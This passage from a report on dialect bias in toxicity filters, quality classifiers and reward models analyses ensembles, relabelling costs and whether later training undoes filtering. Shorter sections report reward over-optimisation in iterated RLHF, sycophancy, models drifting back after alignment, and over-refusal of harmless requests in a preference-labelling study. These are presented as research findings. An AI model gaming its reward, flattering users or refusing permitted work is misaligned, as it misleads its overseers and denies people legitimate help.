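Combining labellers trained on different data should help more. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Dolma's classifier agreed only weakly with the three guard models, which suggests that they make different mistakes. But those agreement figures are averages over many kinds of sentence, and two labellers can disagree about most sentences while both flagging the same harmless ones in AAE. The three guard models came from organisations on three continents and used different lists of harms, but all three flagged sentences about transgender people at a higher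 rate, so an ensemble of them would probably have done the same.

### Adding a classifier that knows the dialect

A developer can build a labeller to correct a known weakness, rather than hope that labellers will differ in a useful way. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) added a specialist in African American English (AAE) to a general toxicity classifier. To make the specialist, they further trained BERT, a small language model, on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, then taught it to classify using only the AAE tweets in a labelled dataset.

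The general classifier judges every tweet first. If it flags one, a dialect detector estimates whether the tweet is in AAE. If the detector labels it AAE, the specialist makes the final decision. The specialist can cancel a flag but never add one, so for any given general classifier, this can only lower false alarms on AAE and raise misses.

The table compares the general classifier alone with the full ensemble on four sets of tweets. A false alarm is a harmless AAE tweet marked as toxic or hateful, and a miss is a toxic or hateful AAE tweet marked as harmless. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

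| Labelled tweets | False alarms, general | False alarms, ensemble | Misses, general | Misses, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets, toxic or not | 30.8% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| About 80,000 tweets, toxic or not | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Combined datasets, toxic or not | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Combined datasets, hateful or not | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The improvements in the first two rows are too small to rely on. Those test sets had only about 13 and 17 harmless AAE tweets, so each improvement is less than one tweet per run. In the last row, the ensemble nearly stopped over-flagging AAE, but it also missed about four fifths of the hateful AAE tweets. Overall accuracy barely changed in any of the four cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the drop in over-flagging or the missed hateful tweets.

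Halevy and colleagues read the 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble got wrong in one run and attributed six of the errors to the human labels, so some of the ensemble's apparent mistakes may be correct. But the specialist learned from the same biased labels as the general classifier. On the dataset of about 80,000 tweets, the ensemble still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as standard English ones, almost exactly the ratio in the annotators' labels. New labels from people who know the dialect would probably reduce the bias more than a new way of combining classifiers.

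The dialect detector is another weak point, since three of the 17 errors were toxic tweets that it had wrongly identified as AAE, including one telling Haitians to kill themselves. The study measured dialect errors directly, unlike most work on ensembles, but nobody trained a language model on the ensemble's labels to see whether the model inherited less bias.

Reward model ensembles can similarly be built so that their members differ on a known bias. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes five reward models trained on different selections of the same preference data. The longer summary was preferred in 20% of pairs in one selection, and in 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% in the others. The members should then disagree about length, which a cautious rule can detect. A developer could do the same with pairs of answers in AAE and standard English, but would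 need to know about the bias in advance and have enough natural AAE to build the selections.

### Ensembles of quality filters

Quality filters differ in what they reject, so pretraining developers have also combined them. To build the web dataset Nemotron-CC (2024), NVIDIA scored each document with three quality classifiers, put the scores on a common scale and kept the highest. A document therefore ranks low only if all three classifiers rank it low, which is equivalent to "flag only if all do", the rule that over-flags least in the voting example.

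How much that helps AAE depends on whether the classifiers favour different kinds of text. Two of the three learned to score educational value from ratings by large language models, much like the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the corpus with the lowest share of AAE in the study by Deas and colleagues. Both would probably give an everyday conversation in AAE a low score. The third classifier favours text that resembles instructions and explanatory answers, so it is unlikely to score the conversation highly either. NVIDIA's researchers judged the dataset by how well models trained on it did on standard benchmarks, which don't measure dialect. Testing the filters for dialect would take much less computation than training a model. Researchers could score a sample of AAE that native speakers have checked, and compare how much of it each classifier keeps with how much the combination keeps.

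## Can later training or periodic relabelling undo it?

A developer can always train a model again, so nothing a model learned from a labeller is strictly permanent. It may still last if undoing it takes more training or more text than the developer can supply. How much it takes depends on how the labels entered the model. Most of the evidence comes from research on other problems, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model.

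### Does later training wash out what a model learned in pretraining?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Christian, Thompson and colleagues asked whether the reward model keeps the original language model's values.

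Researchers tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They had each model score a list of value words as answers to 54 versions of a question like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The original Gemma and Llama models, before any reward training, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

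The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. Every 1,000 training steps, they had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then persisted. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More pairs narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 removed most of it.

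That figure doesn't hold for every reward model. One built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured relationship words even more than the Gemma one, and its gap with the other two had not closed after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models from another team, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed a lot after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

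These values came from pretraining in general, and nobody has traced them to a labeller's errors. The preference pairs weren't chosen to correct them, so a deliberate correction might need far fewer than 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the reward models could change. Even if the gap between two reward models closes, both could still be wrong.

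The result makes post-training look less like an independent check on pretraining. If a filter has left a base model worse at AAE, a reward model built on that base may start with the same weakness and pass it on to the policy it is meant to improve.

Ordinary post-training evidently leaves dialect gaps in place. Elle tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families on reasoning problems in both standard English and AAE, and models in every family did worse in AAE. A possible cause was the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because it tends to split AAE into more of them. But when Elle split the problems into single characters for nine open models, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. At least part of the problem therefore seems to lie in the models' weights, where only training can fix it. The study doesn't show whether a labeller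 caused it.

### Why do corrected models drift back?

Even a successful correction can fade with further fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when they are fine-tuned again. The effect of the first fine-tuning faded quickly, then more slowly once a model was close to its pretraining behaviour. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

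To explain this, Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor that has to fit several datasets at once. When a small new dataset arrives, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|D_i|\,\Delta_i\approx F,$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, $\Delta_i$ is how far the model moves away from it, and $F$ is the same for every dataset. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and a correction used 1 billion, the model would move away from the correction about 15,000 times as far as from its pretraining text. This is too neat to serve as a forecast. The theory treats the datasets as one mixture, whereas a real model sees the correction after pretraining, and the order of training matters.

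*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory and argues that the examples a model predicts worst do the most to return it to its earlier behavior. A developer could leave those examples out of later fine-tuning, but this could also exclude AAE, much as the original filter did. In 93% of Elle's pairs, the models were less certain about the next token in the AAE version.

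Drift is mainly a problem for errors that entered during pretraining, because the model returns to its pretraining behaviour. Further fine-tuning would tend to weaken an error that came from a reward.

### Putting back text that a filter dropped

To undo the effect of removing text from the training data, a developer has to supply that text in later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is for knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a word list to remove about 8% of the pretraining documents, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about it.

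The filtered models resisted relearning the filtered knowledge throughout 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training. Earlier safeguards, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

The researchers supplied very little text compared with what they had removed. If the removed documents were of average length, they came to about 42 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning replaced less than 1% of that. Although much of the removed text was presumably ordinary biology, the experiment shows only that a small amount of text isn't enough to undo the effect of the removal, not that the effect is close to permanent.

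O'Brien and colleagues also found that the result doesn't extend to toxicity. When they tested the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. A dialect involves both knowledge of its grammar and vocabulary and a tendency to write in it. Some text in the dialect also survives most filters, so the dialect is probably easier to restore than the facts in this experiment.

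The filtering method also affects how much later training is needed to undo it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining data, either as whole documents or token by token. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it caught up with the unfiltered one. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge after training. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many.

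Toxicity and quality filters mostly drop whole documents, so their effects may be among the easier to reverse. Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer could teach a model a missing subject fairly efficiently, without retraining it from scratch.

The invented corpus gives a rough idea of the amount of text involved. Suppose a model has trained on 15 trillion tokens of the filtered text, in which AAE makes up 1.66% instead of 2%. It has seen 0.249 trillion tokens of AAE. If the developer adds $x$ trillion more, AAE makes up 2% of all its training text when

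$$\frac{0.249+x}{15+x}=0.02,$$

which gives $x\approx0.052$, or 52 billion tokens. The discarded text contains about 61 billion tokens of harmless AAE, so there is enough if the developer kept it.

However, a model that finishes its training on only AAE would probably write far too much of it. If AAE makes up a fifth of the added text, the developer needs to add about 280 billion tokens, or 2% of the original training run. A company that could pay for the original run could afford this, but it is nearly a thousand times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used.

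Blind spots are harder to fix, because the developer has to remove something from the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing knowledge after training, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Training a new model without the harmful text is more reliable, but it costs as much as training the original.

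### Reassigning tags

If the developer tagged the text instead of dropping it, the model has already learned from it. The developer can correct the tags and continue training until the model connects the "good" tag with harmless AAE.

One partial workaround needs no training. In the invented corpus, 83% of the AAE tagged "bad" is harmless, so the developer could generate text with the "bad" tag and filter it with a better classifier. Few developers would want to run a product that way, since the "bad" tag also makes the model more likely to produce the abuse they were trying to avoid.

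It is unclear how much extra training new tags would need. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked less well when they were introduced late in pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, got more encouraging results with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They introduced the rewritten pages and sample refusals from *Safety Pretraining*, in some models together with its warning marker, either at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. Until these were introduced, the models trained only on safe text.

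Straight after pretraining, the models that started getting the new material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest with ordinary text generation, and the model that never got it was the least safe. When the software used the warning marker to steer generation, an early start was best. An early start also helped more after the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics. The models that had started at 0% or 20% were then the safest with ordinary generation.

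Labels can therefore have a large effect even when they are added more than halfway through pretraining, although 240 billion tokens still remained at that point. But Sam and colleagues added labels to a model that had none, so the labels did not have to overcome wrong associations from earlier tags, as they would if a developer relabelled the data.

### Replacing a reward

An error in a reward is the easiest kind to undo if the developer kept the starting model. The developer can then replace the reward model and rerun the reinforcement learning from that starting model, which leaves no trace of the old reward in the new policy.

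Continuing from the biased policy is tempting because it saves work, but it can preserve the bias completely. Suppose the first round trained the policy $\pi_1$ on the reward $r_{\text{old}}$. The second round starts from $\pi_1$, uses a corrected reward $r_{\text{new}}$, and penalises movement away from $\pi_1$. By the formula for the best policy, the result is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{\text{new}}(x,y)/\lambda}\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(r_{\text{old}}(x,y)+r_{\text{new}}(x,y))/\lambda}.$$

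The new reward adds to the old one instead of replacing it. In the earlier example with $\lambda=0.1$, a half-point penalty for dialect cut the probability of the AAE answer from 50% to 0.7%. If the corrected reward scores both answers equally, that probability stays at 0.7%.

The developer can avoid this by measuring the penalty from the original starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy is then the right one, but training may take a long time to reach it. If the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and each has a 0.7% chance of being in AAE, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them is, so most of the time there is no AAE answer for the new reward to score.

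A habit may also have spread beyond the policy. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models reached GPT-5.5 through example answers in its training data. Rerunning an earlier model's reinforcement learning would not have removed the goblins from those answers.

### Do repeated rounds of reward training help?

Many developers already retrain their reward models regularly on new labels for the current policy's answers, then train the policy again. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 because their reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to be reliable on them.

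Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. The small reward models came closer to the large one with each round, and the policies' scores from the large model improved. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

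The safest method was to restart from the original model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. In one such setup, the average score from the large model never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, although policies that restarted kept improving. Averaging the weights of the latest policy with those from before its training helped, but the worst cases still didn't recover. These results fit the argument for keeping the starting model, although the problem here was over-optimisation, not a bias against a kind of text.

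The large reward model never changed during the experiment, so the rounds could only correct the small models where they differed from it. If the large model was biased, the small models would have learned that bias more accurately with each round.

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training each reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far. That makes sense when the labeller stays the same, but if the labeller improves, the old labels slow the correction. Suppose the old labeller picked a standard English answer over an equally good AAE answer in 80% of pairs, and its replacement picks each half the time. After three old rounds and one new one of equal size, the standard English answer is still marked as better in 72.5% of the pooled pairs.

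A standard reward model turns a preference rate $p$ into a score gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The gap therefore falls from 1.39 to 0.97, and 70% of the bias remains. To remove the rest, the developer would have to relabel the old pairs or leave them out.

### How relabelling works, and what it costs

To relabel a pretraining corpus, the developer starts from the original pool of text, including everything the old labeller rejected. A developer who kept only the filtered corpus can find text that the old labeller wrongly passed, but not text that it wrongly dropped.

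Next, the developer chooses a new labeller and tests it on the old one's known mistakes. The developer then scores the whole pool, sets a threshold, and has people check a sample of the documents whose label changed, to see what the new labeller will do differently. Finally, the developer rebuilds the dataset and trains a model on it.

Without that last step, nothing changes for users. The old labels changed the model's weights during training, and a new score in a database doesn't alter those weights.

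Scoring is cheap compared with training. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. A classifier with 100 million parameters would therefore need

$$2\times10^{8}\times1.5\times10^{13}=3\times10^{21}$$

operations to score 15 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text takes

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

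operations, so scoring adds about 0.05%. The share is higher if the filter is strict, because the developer also has to score the text that it drops. If only 22% of the pool passes, as with DeepMind's strictest filter, scoring adds about 0.2%. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the classifier used 0.83% of the training computation, partly because the language model was only about a tenth of the size assumed here.

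If a 70-billion-parameter model scored every token itself, it would use a third as much computation as training did. This is one reason developers have a large model label only a sample, then train a small classifier to copy its labels.

Training on the new labels takes far more compute than producing them. Relabelling therefore adds the least compute just before a pretraining run that the developer has already planned, when the only addition is the scoring, which takes almost none.

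### Correcting only the suspicious labels

A developer who trains on preference pairs may not need to relabel all of them. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of trusted examples to estimate which training labels make a reward model worse, and flips those labels. In one test, the researchers deliberately flipped 6.56% of the labels in a dataset for studying bias towards long answers. Retraining after the correction raised accuracy on a test of concise answers by up to 14%. In a similar test for sycophancy, the gain was up to 16%. The researchers didn't train policies on the corrected reward models.

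This method can find systematic errors because the trusted examples represent the bias. To find dialect bias, the developer would need pairs that AAE speakers had judged.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) corrects labels while it trains a policy directly on preference pairs. It adjusts a label only if the label differs from the model's own ranking of the pair. When the researchers flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels, the corrections fell mostly on the flipped ones. The resulting policy beat one trained by the standard method on clean labels.

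The same rule is a weakness when the errors are systematic. If the model has already learned to prefer standard English, its predictions match labels that mark down AAE, so the method leaves those labels unchanged and might even adjust the correct ones.

### What can go wrong with new labels?

A new labeller trained on the old one's labels may repeat its mistakes. Rathi and Radford tested a version of this by training a larger classifier on labels from a weak one. The larger classifier outperformed the weak one when they labelled single tokens, but was consistently worse when they labelled whole documents, which is how most toxicity and quality filters work. The test covered only medical text, but it suggests that a bigger model won't necessarily correct bad labels. Labellers trained on the same human annotations may also share mistakes, even if different teams built them.

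The new labeller's own pretraining text can also cause problems. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered text could tell medical text from other text almost as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. But they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since they had learned little about either. A labeller built on a model that has seen little AAE might likewise recognise the dialect without being able to tell an insult from a joke in it. If a developer uses each generation of models to filter text for the next, each round could remove a little more of the dialect.

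The labeller's standards may also change without the developer noticing. When researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version of Perspective, it classified only about half as many as toxic. Suppose a developer keeps the old scores for old web pages and uses the new version for recent ones. Harmless AAE from 2019 might carry a "bad" tag while similar text from 2025 carries a "good" one. The model could then learn to associate the "good" tag with recent topics.

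The developer can catch such changes by rescoring a fixed set of texts at every relabelling. Since the texts stay the same, a change in their labels means that the labeller has changed. The developer can then rescore the whole corpus with one version of the labeller, or convert the two sets of scores to a common scale if both versions rank texts in the same order.

Even an up-to-date labeller has to follow somebody's norms. People who use "queer" as a neutral word for themselves and people who remember it mainly as an insult may both be describing current usage. If the developer goes by a majority vote among general annotators, that vote will usually override a small community's view of its own language, however recent the labels are. The date of a text also matters. A new labeller that treats "queer" as harmless could pass a hostile page from 1985, while an old one might reject a friendly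 page from last week.

Regular relabelling also gives whoever controls the labeller repeated chances to change the model's behaviour. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the weights in a reward model, the political lean of the trained models changed too. A developer could make the same kind of change and call it an update to old labels. Publishing a sample of the documents whose labels changed, with the reasons, would let outsiders see what the update did.

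### Has anyone compared old labels with new ones?

To test relabelling directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on a labeller's old scores and one on its new scores, and compare their errors. No such experiment on pretraining seems to have been published.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) comes closest to testing relabelling. The study trained the same model on the same 443 pairs of answers with two sets of labels, one from a judge and one from a method it calls "prompt-shared". With the prompt-shared labels, the model refused harmless requests 5.11 percentage points less often than with the judge's labels (95% interval 4.69 to 5.53). Refusals of toxic requests barely changed.

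This shows that different labels on the same text can change how often a model over-refuses, even with a few hundred examples. But neither set of labels was an update of the other, and the experiment covered preference training, not pretraining. The model trained on the prompt-shared labels also hit the length limit more often when answering harmless requests (71% of answers, compared with 66%), so fewer refusals may not have meant better answers.

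A pretraining version of this experiment could use models as small as those of Korbak and colleagues. Researchers could download more than one version of an open toxicity classifier, tag the same corpus with each, train several small models on each set of tags, and test them all on harmless AAE. They could also continue training the models that learned from the old tags on the new ones, and measure how much of the difference disappears.
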